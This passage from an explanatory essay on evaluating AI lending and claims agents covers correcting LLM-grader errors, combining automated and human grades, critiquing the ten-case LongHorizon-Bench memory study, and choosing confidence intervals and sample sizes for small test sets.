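A better approach is for experts to review every disagreement between the system and the records. If they reviewed only the system's extra flags, corrections could only raise its score. They should also review a random sample of the checks where the system and the records agree, since staff and the system can miss the same problem.

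### Graders make mistakes too

A simple program can check whether a system answered "deny" or paid $6,800. Letters and explanations are harder to score. Richardson and colleagues measured how similar an explanation's text was to the correct one, but two almost identical sentences can differ on the number that matters. Other tests, including CXBench, use an automated grader.

Automated graders can give high scores to plausible answers that lack support. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a case in which two leading models gave an agent's answer 0.85 or more out of 1, although the agent had never retrieved the document that the answer depended on. Flynt's rule-based check of the agent's activity log gave it 0. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a good reason to use such checks where possible. For the $20,000 loan, a program could check whether the agent opened the bank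 statements before it stated when the freelance income began. Testers will still need graders for questions that a program like this can't judge, such as whether the letter was clear.

#### Correcting the pass rate

Suppose a grader passes or fails each letter that an agent writes. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of acceptable letters that it passes. Its specificity, c, is the share of unacceptable letters that it fails. If a share θ of the letters is truly acceptable, the grader correctly passes θs of all letters and wrongly passes (1 − θ)(1 − c). The observed pass rate, p, is the sum:

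p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − c) = (1 − c) + θ(s + c − 1)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for graders.

For example, experts judge 100 letters acceptable and 100 unacceptable. The grader passes 90 of the acceptable letters and fails 70 of the unacceptable ones, so s = 0.9 and c = 0.7. It then passes 660 of 1,000 new letters. The corrected rate is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.60 = 60%. If 600 of the new letters are acceptable, the grader passes 540 of them and 120 of the 400 unacceptable ones, which makes 660.

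A different grader can give the same pass rate when the true rate is quite different. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, and measured a sensitivity of 61/70 (87.1%) and a specificity of 91/94 (96.8%). If a grader with those rates passed 66% of the letters, correcting for its errors would raise the pass rate to 75%.

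Grader errors shrink the measured differences between systems. If a grader passes 90% of correct decisions (s = 0.9) and fails 70% of incorrect ones (c = 0.7), a true gap of ten points between two systems appears as six, because s + c − 1 is 0.6. The same grader's raw pass rate is too high for systems whose true rate is below 75% and too low for those above it.

The corrected figure of 60% is less precise than it looks, because s and c are also estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that accounts for this, and it produces a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%. Ignoring the grader's errors would give a narrower interval, 63% to 69%, that excludes the true rate.

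If the experts had graded 200 randomly chosen letters without the automated grader, the interval would have been about 53% to 67%. Using this grader is therefore worse than using none, at least with this correction. Lee and colleagues calculate that a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity is worth using only if both are above roughly 85%, even with unlimited letters to grade. None of the seven graders they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers was good enough, though one was on an easier benchmark.

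#### Where the correction fails

The formula divides by s + c − 1, so it becomes unstable as that number approaches zero. A grader with s + c = 1 is as likely to pass a bad letter as a good one, so its pass rate contains no information about how many letters are good. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a weak grader used in practice, for agents that handle transactions. It caught only about a fifth of the kinds of problem that people had found. When such a grader reports almost no problems, we learn very little about how many there are.

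Measuring a grader's error rates on one system and reusing them for another can also mislead. Suppose System B writes more fluently than System A, so the grader passes half of B's unacceptable letters but only 30% of A's. If 55% of B's letters are acceptable, the grader passes 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 72% of them. Correcting this with A's error rates gives (0.72 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 70%. A's true rate is 60%, so B appears ten points better than A when it is five points worse.

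Fiedler (2026) found a reversal like this in real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. A comparison that used the same grader error rates for both models favoured the wrong model with high confidence. On biology questions, one grader's value of s + c − 1 was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. A tester who compares two systems should therefore measure the grader's errors on each.

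### Correcting many grades with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a grader with human judgement. The grader scores every letter, and experts also score a small random sample. The estimate is

human pass rate in the sample + λ × (grader's pass rate overall − grader's pass rate in the sample)

The term in brackets shows whether the sample happened to contain unusually good or bad letters, as judged by the grader. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how closely the grader's scores follow the experts'. If the grader is useless, λ is near 0 and the human result barely changes.

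Suppose the grader again passes 660 of 1,000 letters, and experts score a random sample of 100. The experts pass 60 of these and the grader passes 67, with 54 passed by both. The grader's pass rate is one point higher on the sample than on all 1,000 letters, so the estimate moves slightly below the experts' 60%. With λ = 0.6, the estimate is 0.60 + 0.6 × (0.66 − 0.67) = 0.594, or 59.4%.

The benefit is in precision. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human scores that would be equally precise without a grader:

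effective number = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of letters that experts scored, N is the total, and ρ is the correlation between the experts' scores and the grader's. In the example ρ² is 0.36, so the 100 human scores combined with the automated grades are as informative as 100 / (1 − 0.36 × 0.9), or about 148, human scores alone. That is a useful gain, but 1,000 automated grades are still far less informative than 1,000 human ones.

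Arawjo recommends at least 30 human scores per system and a ρ² of at least 0.4, and considers a grader with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. Two conditions matter more than these thresholds. The sample must be random, so a lender can't use only letters that customers complained about. The developer also mustn't have adjusted the grader's instructions using the same letters, because that would make the grader look more accurate than it is on other letters.

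An automated grader's scores need correcting even when they agree closely with people's. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a grader had a kappa of 0.81 with human scores, but tests on its raw scores had a false positive rate of about 37% instead of the intended 5%.

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction when the mix of good and bad outputs differs between the human-scored sample and the test, because prediction-powered inference is then biased. A lender testing its own agent can avoid this problem by drawing the sample at random from the agent's letters. Both methods treat the experts' scores as the truth, so the corrected figure is only as accurate as those scores.

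### What a test on real files would look like

One way to judge invented files is to test whether people can tell them from real ones. For *ExtractBench Pro* (2026), a set of artificial business documents, six volunteers saw pairs of pages and tried to pick the real one. They were right 37.9% of the time, which the researchers consider a good result because a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. But the volunteers could decline to choose. Someone who declined 40% of the time and was right on 63% of the remaining pairs would get about the same score while doing better than chance. The volunteers also weren't experts, and a file can have convincing pages even if its evidence is unrealistically tidy.

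Comparing how systems score on artificial and real material is more useful. *RealityBench* (2026) compared 22 models that interpret images, on tasks that included reading a tape measure, naming the side of a car in view and rating damage to car panels. The correlation between the models' rankings on artificial and real images was 0.68 for the tape measure, 0.79 for the side of the car and 0.63 for the damage, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For these tasks, artificial images were a fair but far from perfect guide to which models did better on real ones.

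A lender could run a similar test on loan files, even though privacy prevents it from publishing them. Voboril processed real client data within the bank's cloud service, under a contract that barred the provider from training on it.

The lender would draw 200 closed files at random, not just files with known problems. Two experts would decide each one separately, from the documents available on the day of the original decision, and a third would settle disagreements. "The file doesn't settle it" would have to be an allowed answer. A writer would then make a clean, constructed twin of each file, with the same facts and the same correct decision, and the lender would run several systems on both versions. One system's results might look like this:

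| | Right on the real file | Wrong on the real file |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the twin | 150 | 34 |
| Wrong on the twin | 6 | 10 |

This system scores 92% on the constructed twins and 78% on the real files, so the constructed test overstates its accuracy by 14 percentage points. If the gap were only one or two points for most systems, the objection to constructed files would be much weaker. If the gaps were large but the systems ranked in the same order on both tests, constructed files would still be useful for choosing between systems, though not for predicting how many mistakes a system would make on real files.

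The most useful cases are the 34 in which the system got only the clean twin right. The lender could find the defect in each real file, such as a leftover list of covenants, and add it to the twin. If the system then failed on the twin too, testers could make constructed files more realistic by copying such defects into them. If it still succeeded, the experts would have to look for something else in the real file that the twin lacked.

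## The LongHorizon-Bench study and the case for small case sets

Good cases take time to write and check, so many tests have only a few. LongHorizon-Bench, which Srinivasan released in April 2026, has ten: five artificial mortgage applications and five artificial insurance claims. It scores the decision, the facts, the reasoning and the denial notice separately. Ten cases are plenty to support some of its conclusions but far too few to support others.

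### What the test measures

Factual precision is the share of the required facts (figures, dates and identifiers such as a policy number) that appear in the agent's output:

factual precision = required facts in the output / all required facts

This score measures recall but not precision, as those terms are used for MortarBench, so an agent that gave all six required figures and made up a seventh would still score 1.

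Reasoning coherence applies the same idea to the explanation. A grader reads the agent's rationale and judges whether it supports each point that a correct explanation should make:

reasoning coherence = required points that the rationale supports / all required points

Decision accuracy is 1 if the agent's decision matches the reference decision and 0 if it doesn't. Compliance reconstruction concerns the denial notice. The grader checks whether the notice is specific enough and cites the provisions that apply:

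compliance = 1 if the case needs no denial notice or the notice is adequate, otherwise 0

The last measure, calibrated abstention, is about referral and applies to a whole set of cases. It pairs coverage with accuracy on the decided cases. Srinivasan also reports a stricter figure that counts referrals as errors:

strict accuracy = correct decisions / all cases, including referred ones

### One loan, from file to score

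Case L01 is the 27,557-character mortgage file with an income of $147,500 and a debt-to-income ratio of 33.4%. The agent receives it in 82 pieces. In the run that Srinivasan describes, the agent could carry a summary of at most 5,352 characters into the decision. The reference decision is to approve. A correct explanation should say that the applicant's employment gap in 2024 was documented medical leave, not a sign of unstable income, and that the debt-to-income ratio and the credit score of 779 are the main figures behind the decision.

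The agent approved the loan and scored as follows:

| Measure | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 6/6 = 1.00 | All six required figures appeared |
| Reasoning coherence | 1/2 = 0.50 | The grader found the point about the main figures but not the one about medical leave |
| Decision accuracy | 1.00 | The decision matched |
| Compliance | 1.00 | An approval needs no denial notice |

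Srinivasan attributes the missing half-point to a fault in the measurement. The software kept only the first 220 characters of the rationale, and the medical leave came later. This explanation doesn't quite work, because those characters don't mention the debt ratio or the credit score either, only "a strong credit and financial profile". If the grader received just the shortened text, it scored the main figures leniently. If it received the whole rationale, the shortening can't explain why it missed the medical leave.

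A denial tests more. In the cracked-foundation claim, the notice had to cite the policy's Exclusion 9, the exclusion for settling, and the agent cited it. Srinivasan gives this run full marks on all four measures, but the explanation of the factual score lists only four of the five required facts, omitting the policy's $370,000 limit. If the agent also omitted the limit, the factual score should be 0.80.

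### How the agents remember a file

A current model's input could hold many files of this length, but LongHorizon-Bench limits how much text the agent can carry into the decision, so a short file poses some of the problems of a very long one. The three memory budgets are 50%, 20% and 5% of the average file, or 13,381, 5,352 and 1,338 characters. The smallest is a little over 200 words.

The main stage compared five designs:

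- A running summary, which the model rewrites after reading each piece, with instructions to preserve facts.
- Keyword retrieval, which stores the pieces unchanged and fetches the ones whose words best match the task.
- Sorted memory, which stores factual pieces unchanged and summarises the reasoning. Srinivasan tested two versions. One fetches the best-matching facts and the other passes on its whole store of facts.
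- Swapped memory, a control that summarises the facts and retrieves the reasoning.

Each design attempted each case once at each budget, for a total of 150 runs (5 × 3 × 10). The main stage cost $11.70, or about 8 cents a run. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model from October 2025, both made and graded the decisions.

Later stages added two more designs, a fixed form and a full log. The fixed form sorts information into set fields, and Srinivasan tried it on five cases at the middle budget. The full log keeps every piece of information unchanged until the decision, when one model call reads the whole log and extracts the relevant facts, reasoning and compliance notes within the budget. Srinivasan ran the full log on five cases at the middle budget and on all ten at the other two budgets.

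None of these designs has the model decide directly from the whole file. That comparison would have been useful, especially since the full-log design already makes a call that reads everything.

### The prediction that failed

Srinivasan registered three predictions before the main stage. The results, in percentage points, were:

| Prediction | Largest budget | Middle budget | Smallest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
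| The summary's factual precision will be at least 15 points below retrieval's | 81 above | 93 above | 38 above |
| Retrieval's reasoning coherence will be at least 10 points below the summary's | 65 below | 53 below | 7 below |
| Sorted memory's decision accuracy will be at least 10 points above the better of the summary and retrieval | 60 below | 70 below | 20 below |

The first prediction was badly wrong. Across the three budgets, the running summary preserved 75% of the required facts, while keyword retrieval found 5%. Srinivasan's explanation is that keyword retrieval fetched passages that were on the task's topic but lacked the necessary figures.

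This can't fully explain sorted memory's low scores, because even the version that passed on its whole store of facts recovered only about 8% of the required facts at the middle budget. Something may have gone wrong earlier, perhaps in the sorting. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that a 0% pass rate over many attempts usually means the task is broken, not that the agent is incapable. The summary solved these tasks, so they weren't broken, but scores this close to zero are a reason to check how the retrieval designs were built.

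Retrieval has done much better elsewhere. In *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), an agent read a long document containing twelve facts and compressed its memory at intervals. It recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts when each summary replaced the last, and about 95% when it could retrieve the original text. Finding twelve particular facts is probably easier than finding everything relevant to a mortgage. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026), a proposal for storing the memories of personal assistants, cites earlier research in which compressing conversations lowered accuracy overall, but extracted facts helped with questions that spanned several conversations. Srinivasan's result is therefore good evidence against this retrieval set-up but weak evidence against retrieval in general.

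### Two designs at the smallest budget

At the two larger budgets, the running summary and the full log both decided every case correctly. At the smallest budget they separated:

| Measure | Full log | Running summary |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 91% | 39% |
| Reasoning coherence | 80% | 27% |
| Correct decisions | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Compliance | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

In *Stateless Decision Memory for Enterprise AI Agents*, a companion paper on the same ten cases, Srinivasan (2026) attributes the gap to repeated loss. The model rewrites the summary 82 to 96 times per file and can't recover a fact once it is dropped. If a fact from the first piece has a 99.9% chance of surviving each rewrite, it has a 92% chance of surviving 82 rewrites. At 99% per rewrite, that chance falls to 44%.

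Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) found the same kind of loss in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, when they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compress the instructions of 20 working agents. One round of compression preserved 53% of the safety rules, and five rounds preserved 10%. A lender's agent that summarises its own instructions could lose a rule such as the 12-month condition on income.

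The full log was also cheaper at the smallest memory budget, at 1.4 cents per decision against an estimated 16.5 cents for the summary, which needs a model call for every piece. Srinivasan suggests using the full log when a file is more than about ten times the size of the memory budget. The study tested ratios of 2, 5 and 20, so the point where the full log becomes the better choice is somewhere between 5 and 20, and ten is a guess.

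At the middle budget, the fixed form got four of five decisions correct, only one fewer than the summary. Its lower factual precision, 55% against the summary's 95%, is a stronger reason to doubt it.

### The referral test

The referral test added a check to the running summary. Before deciding a case, the model had to confirm that the summary contained every required fact. If any fact was missing, the agent referred the case. At the middle budget, the agent decided two of the ten cases, both correctly, and referred the other eight.

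Without the check, the same design had decided all ten cases correctly, so all eight referrals were unnecessary. At the $60 per review used earlier, they would cost a lender $480. According to Srinivasan, the check treated lightly reworded facts as missing.

A later set of runs varied how strict the check was. The system decided three cases under the strict version, six under the moderate version and seven under the permissive version, again all correctly. It had originally decided only two, fewer than under even the strict version, so the referral rate depends heavily on how the tester words the check, and perhaps on chance.

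Srinivasan also concludes that all six memory designs fail on referral, because they decide every case. This seems harsh, since all ten files have a definite answer and the summary found every one at the middle budget. A fair test needs cases that the agent would otherwise get wrong. Srinivasan leaves building such a set to future work, but the study already had one, because the summary got five of the ten cases wrong at the smallest budget. Running the check at that budget would have shown whether it referred those five and let the other five through.

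### Why a small set can be enough

Srinivasan calls the study a pilot and claims that the differences point in a consistent direction, not that the test was large enough to establish statistical significance. For a pilot, using only ten cases has real advantages.

All five designs in the main stage decided the same ten files, so none could do better just by getting easier files. At the middle budget, the summary decided all ten correctly and retrieval decided three. The summary was therefore right on all seven files where the two differed.

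The differences were also very large. At the middle budget, the gap in factual precision averaged 93 points over the ten files. The gap on any one file can be at most 100 points, so if the summary had done better on only nine files, the average could have been at most 90. The summary therefore did better on all ten, and one odd file can't explain the result.

Anthropic similarly advises developers to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects that a small set can detect. It adds that more mature agents may need larger and harder sets. LongHorizon-Bench has 10 cases, half the low end of that range, and they come from templates rather than observed failures.

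A small set of cases can test a prediction cheaply. Srinivasan expected summaries to score at least 15 points below retrieval, but a test costing $11.70 found that they scored up to 93 points above it in this set-up. A larger set would have measured the gap more precisely, but the prediction would still have been wrong. It also wouldn't have shown that a better search could reverse the result, since even a thousand files would have been searched with the same keyword method. The money for a larger set would have been better spent on testing a second kind of retrieval.

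A small set can also disprove a claim that something never happens. If a vendor promises that its agent never approves a loan without proof of income, one such approval disproves the claim. Voboril's system found that collateral was missing in one of 11 applications, which disproved any claim that the bank's reviewers catch every exception. Somebody has to check the case first, because an apparent failure may be a mistake in the answer key. A small set can't prove that an agent never makes mistakes, because the agent could get ten out of ten decisions right even if its true accuracy were well below 100%.

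A person can also read every output from ten cases. Reading 150 rationales would take perhaps a few days and would reveal causes that aren't visible in the scores, such as whether the retrieval designs ever retrieved the applicant's income. LongHorizon-Bench lost most of this advantage by keeping only 220 characters of each rationale.

Psychology's well-developed defence of small samples fits this study poorly. In *Small is beautiful*, Smith and Little (2018) point out that some of the field's most durable findings came from very few people. Hermann Ebbinghaus, for example, worked out how memory fades by testing only himself. Such studies make up for having few participants by observing each one many times under tight control. In a test of AI, the system is the participant and the cases are the trials, so the equivalent would be one agent facing hundreds of files. If we treat each file as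 a participant instead, the equivalent would be ten files with many runs each, at many memory budgets. LongHorizon-Bench has only one run per file at each of three budgets.

### Where ten cases fall short

The main results rest on these numbers of cases and runs:

| Result | Cases | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preserves 75% of required facts, retrieval 5% | 10 | 30 per design |
| Fixed form decides 80% correctly | 5 | 5 |
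| Full log decides 100% correctly, all budgets | 10 | 25 |
| Full log beats summary at the smallest budget, 100% to 50% | 10 | 10 per design |
| Full log and summary both decide 100% correctly at the middle budget | 5 | 5 per design |
| Referral check decides 20% of cases | 10 | 10 |
| Strictness sweep decides 30% to 70% | 10 | 10 per version |

The 30 runs in the first row come from ten files, each run at three budgets. A file with an unusually clear income statement therefore improves the summary three times.

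There are only five loan cases and five insurance claims, so one case changes the loan or claims score by 20 points. In the companion paper, Srinivasan argues that ten cases is a large number given the cost of constructing them, but accepts that five are too few to test loans and claims separately. Putting 100 cases through the main stage would cost only about $117 at 8 cents a run, so the expense is in making them.

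Other studies with this few cases per group limit their conclusions. *SQBench* (2026), a test of agents on business tasks, has five tasks for each combination of industry and task type. It states that its results describe this set of tasks and don't establish general differences between industries. In *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026), a study of agent memory, one scenario could move some scores by 12 to 25 points, so the paper considers only whether each difference was positive or negative. The same approach suits LongHorizon-Bench's five-case comparisons.

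Each combination was also run only once, so the scores don't capture variation between runs. Srinivasan replayed the full log's extraction step ten times on each of three long files, with the model's randomness setting at zero. The ten extracts from each file were all different, although their first 200 characters matched. Nobody measured how often such differences change a decision. The two papers give different compliance scores for the full log at the largest budget, 90% in one and 100% in the other, which is a difference of one notice in ten cases.

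#### Compliance and the second grader

The compliance check is easier to pass than it looks because approvals pass automatically. If four of ten cases were denials and the agent wrote an unlawful notice for all four, it would still score 60%. In the main stage, keyword retrieval made the right decision in about 11 of 30 runs but passed on compliance in about 17, so at least six runs passed despite a wrong decision. A score for denials alone would be more useful to a lender.

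Srinivasan also had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, regrade all 150 runs from the main stage. The two graders' compliance scores had a correlation of 0.96 and differed by an average of 0.02. The automatic passes probably account for some of this agreement, since graders have little to disagree about when an approval needs no notice.

The two graders' scores for reasoning coherence had a correlation of only 0.55, so one grader's scores explain about 30% of the variation in the other's (0.55²). The summary still beat retrieval in 80% of the paired cases, so the direction of that result doesn't depend on the choice of grader, but the size of the gap might. The second grader, like the first, saw only the 220-character previews, and some of the disagreement may come from the two models guessing differently about text that neither could see.

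Both graders and the agent are Anthropic models. The companion paper describes this as a small risk because the factual and decision scores don't depend on a grader, and the graded scores rise and fall with them. The first reason is sound. The second is reassuring about the graders but in tension with Srinivasan's larger claim that the measures are independent of one another. If the reasoning and compliance scores mostly follow the factual and decision scores, a tester learns less from scoring them separately, and ten cases are too few to tell how often they differ.

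## How precisely a small case set measures one system

A system that decides 80% of loan files correctly has an 11% chance of getting ten out of ten right. At 90%, the chance is 35%. Systems with quite different accuracy rates can therefore get a perfect score on ten files, and a confidence interval gives the range of rates compatible with that score.

### What the calculation assumes

Suppose a system decides each file correctly with probability θ. The chance of exactly k correct decisions on n files is

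C(n, k) × θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k files it gets right. This is the binomial model. For a perfect score it reduces to θ^n, which is how 0.8^10 gives 11%.

The first of the model's two assumptions is that the cases are independent, so a mistake on one file doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. Files written from one template, or repeated runs of the same file, break this assumption and give less information than the same number of independent cases.

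The second assumption is that the cases are drawn at random from the population of interest. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions, and its interval is wider because it accounts for chance in which questions were included in the test. A lender nearly always wants to know generalized accuracy, since it already knows the answers to its test files.

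### When the cases were written to be hard

Test authors often write difficult cases on purpose. An interval calculated from those cases estimates the system's accuracy on other cases that the same author might have written in the same way, which can differ greatly from its accuracy on ordinary applications.

Suppose a system gets 60 of 100 hard files right. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on hard files runs from about 50% to 69%. If only 10% of the lender's applications are that hard, and the system gets 95% of the rest right, its accuracy on all applications is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 95% = 91.5%. That is far outside the interval, and writing more hard files would narrow the interval without moving it toward 91.5%.

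The lender can fix this by scoring hard and routine files separately and weighting the two scores by how common each kind is. It can also take files in the order they arrive instead of choosing them. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends consecutive cases because medical practice includes unclear cases as well as textbook ones.

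The ten files in LongHorizon-Bench aren't a random sample of any lender's work. The intervals below are still useful for them, but they only describe how a system would do on further files built from the same templates.

### Why the textbook interval fails

The interval in most introductory textbooks is

observed accuracy ± 1.96 × √(observed accuracy × (1 − observed accuracy) / n)

When the system decides all ten files correctly, the observed accuracy is 1, so the term under the root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Taken literally, this interval means that the system never makes a mistake, a conclusion that ten files are too few to support. The formula gives the same interval for five correct out of five, or two out of two.

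The formula goes wrong because it uses the observed score to estimate how much the score could vary. It also relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations follows a bell curve. The curve fits poorly when there are few cases or accuracy is near 100%. With 11 of 13 cases correct, for example, the textbook interval runs from 65% to 104%.

### Two intervals that work better

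The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but calculates the variation from the true accuracy θ instead of the observed one. It includes every θ that satisfies

|observed accuracy − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ) / n)

For a perfect score, the left side is 1 − θ. Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − θ gives 1 − θ ≤ 1.96² × θ / n, which rearranges to

θ ≥ n / (n + 1.96²)

With ten files the lower limit is 10 / 13.84 = 72%. For k correct out of n, solving the same inequality (with z = 1.96) gives

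(k + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial model directly. Its lower limit is the θ at which a score at least as high as the observed one has a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the θ at which a score no higher than the observed one has that same chance. For a score of ten out of ten, the lower limit solves θ^10 = 0.025, which gives θ = 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 69%.

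Here are the three intervals for each of five scores from earlier sections. The first four are LongHorizon-Bench results, and the last is the number of recorded policy exceptions that Voboril's system found.

| Correct | Textbook | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% to 100% | 57% to 100% | 48% to 100% |
| 2 of 2 | 100% to 100% | 34% to 100% | 16% to 100% |
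| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% | 24% to 76% | 19% to 81% |
| 11 of 13 | 65% to 104% | 58% to 96% | 55% to 98% |

The 5 of 5 result is compatible with a system that is wrong about half the time. The 2 of 2 result comes from the referral test, where the agent decided only two cases, so we can learn almost nothing about accuracy from it. The 13 exceptions came from only 11 applications, so they may not be independent, and the true uncertainty for that result is probably a little larger than the table shows.

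### Which interval to use

Statisticians mostly agree that the textbook interval is unsuitable for small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulated AI tests to measure how often this and other kinds of interval contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the textbook "95%" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

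The paper's full title warns against using the method with fewer than "a few hundred" cases, but Bowyer and colleagues say there is no fixed number above which it is safe, since the number depends on the accuracy, among other things.

Arawjo found a larger failure in September 2026, in simulations for evalstats, a free software package that chooses statistical methods for small AI tests. The textbook intervals contained the true value 69.1% of the time with 15 cases and 91.3% with 100. The simulations included many pass rates close to 0% or 100%, where the method performs worst. A system with 98% accuracy has a 74% chance of a perfect score on 15 cases, which produces a textbook interval of 100% to 100% that excludes the true accuracy. Wilson intervals contained the true value about 95% to 96% of the time at every sample size.

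Bootstrapping doesn't help. It draws new samples from the test's own results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score each time. If all ten results are correct, every new sample is also all correct, so the interval again has zero width. Bootstrapping is a common way to calculate intervals, as McKinney and colleagues note, but in both sets of simulations it did poorly on small samples. Arawjo advises against it below 100 cases.

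Researchers disagree about whether to use Wilson or exact intervals. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson because exact intervals are unnecessarily wide. In Arawjo's simulations, exact intervals contained the true value 97.6% of the time instead of 95%, and were about 10% wider than Wilson intervals. The argument for exact intervals is that they contain the true value at least 95% of the time whatever the true accuracy is, while Wilson intervals do so only on average. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) points out that intervals that reach 95% only on average don't strictly qualify as confidence intervals, because their coverage is sometimes too low.

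This matters most for perfect scores on tiny samples. Wilson's lower limit for two out of two is 34%, but a system with that accuracy would get both files right about 12% of the time. The same calculation gives 5.8% for five out of five and 3.9% for ten out of ten. The exact method sets the lower limit so that this chance is 2.5% in each case.

The Wilson interval is a good default for describing a score, but the exact interval is safer if a lender or regulator intends to rely on the lower limit as a minimum. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) reaches much the same conclusion about the same problem in physics, where researchers measure how often a detector works.

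Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from an assumption about how likely each accuracy was before the test. If all accuracies were equally likely, ten correct decisions out of ten give an interval from 71.5% to 99.8%. Under that assumption, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of being in that range, which isn't a correct reading of the other intervals. But the range excludes 100%, so it would always be wrong about a perfect system.

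Evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases, so it would not analyse LongHorizon-Bench. Arawjo describes the cut-off as only loosely based on the simulations. Even a very wide exact interval seems more useful to a reader than the "100%" alone.

### How many error-free cases are enough?

A lender may only want to know that a system's error rate is below some limit. It can then put the whole 5% risk of being wrong on one side, instead of 2.5% on each. If the true error rate is e, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − e)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, the lender needs enough cases that a system with a 5% error rate would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

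0.95^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

That means 59 cases without an error. For a limit of 1%, the same calculation gives 299.

By the rule of three, the upper limit on the error rate after n error-free cases is roughly 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − e) is about −e when e is small. With 300 cases, the limit is 1%. The approximation is less accurate for small sets. At ten cases it gives 30%, and the exact figure is 26%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the underlying result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

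A lower confidence level requires fewer cases. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing automated control systems, calculates that about 45 failure-free runs are enough to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Very low limits are impractical to test, though. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take about three billion failure-free runs.

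The precision of a false approval rate depends on how many files should be denied, because a false approval is possible only on those files. In the earlier set of 100 loan files, only 15 should be denied under the policy. If a system wrongly approved none of them, its false approval rate could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/15)). Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 files that should be denied, again with no false approvals, or about 393 files drawn at random.

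#### What to do about the first error

A good system can easily fail a test that allows no errors. If its true error rate is 1%, it has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 cases without one. The lender can allow an error or two if it uses more cases:

| Limit on the error rate | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
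| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

With 124 cases and two errors allowed, the system with a 1% error rate passes 87% of the time.

The lender has to choose a row and column before it starts. If it plans on 59 cases but adds 34 more after seeing one error, a system with an error rate of exactly 5% has two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing is 7.5% instead of 5%. *CORE-RL* suggests adding cases only while the early results still allow a pass, which saves money but creates this problem if the tester keeps using the fixed-sample formula. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses limits that remain valid however often the tester looks at the results, but they require a somewhat larger sample.

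Even an error-free result may not distinguish an acceptable system from a slightly worse one. A run of 299 error-free cases is only about 4.5 times as likely from a system with a 0.5% error rate as from one with a 1% rate. Kaur calculates that it takes 458 error-free cases for that ratio to reach ten.

### How many cases for a margin of five points?

Most systems make some errors, and the lender then wants to know the accuracy to within a few points. For an expected accuracy θ and a margin d, the number of cases is about

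n = 1.96² × θ(1 − θ) / d²

Measuring an accuracy of around 80% to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 246 cases (3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025). This formula comes from the textbook interval, but the Wilson interval is nearly the same at this size. A system that got 197 of 246 cases right would have a Wilson interval of 74.6% to 84.6%.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases, because the sample size formula squares the margin. A margin of 10 points around 80% takes 62 cases, and a margin of 2.5 points takes 984. A margin of 5 points around 50% takes 385, because scores vary most at 50%.

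### Two hundred cases in twenty cells

Suppose a company tests an agent on 200 files and the agent gets 160 right, an accuracy of 80%. The 95% Wilson interval is 74% to 85%, which is precise enough for many purposes.

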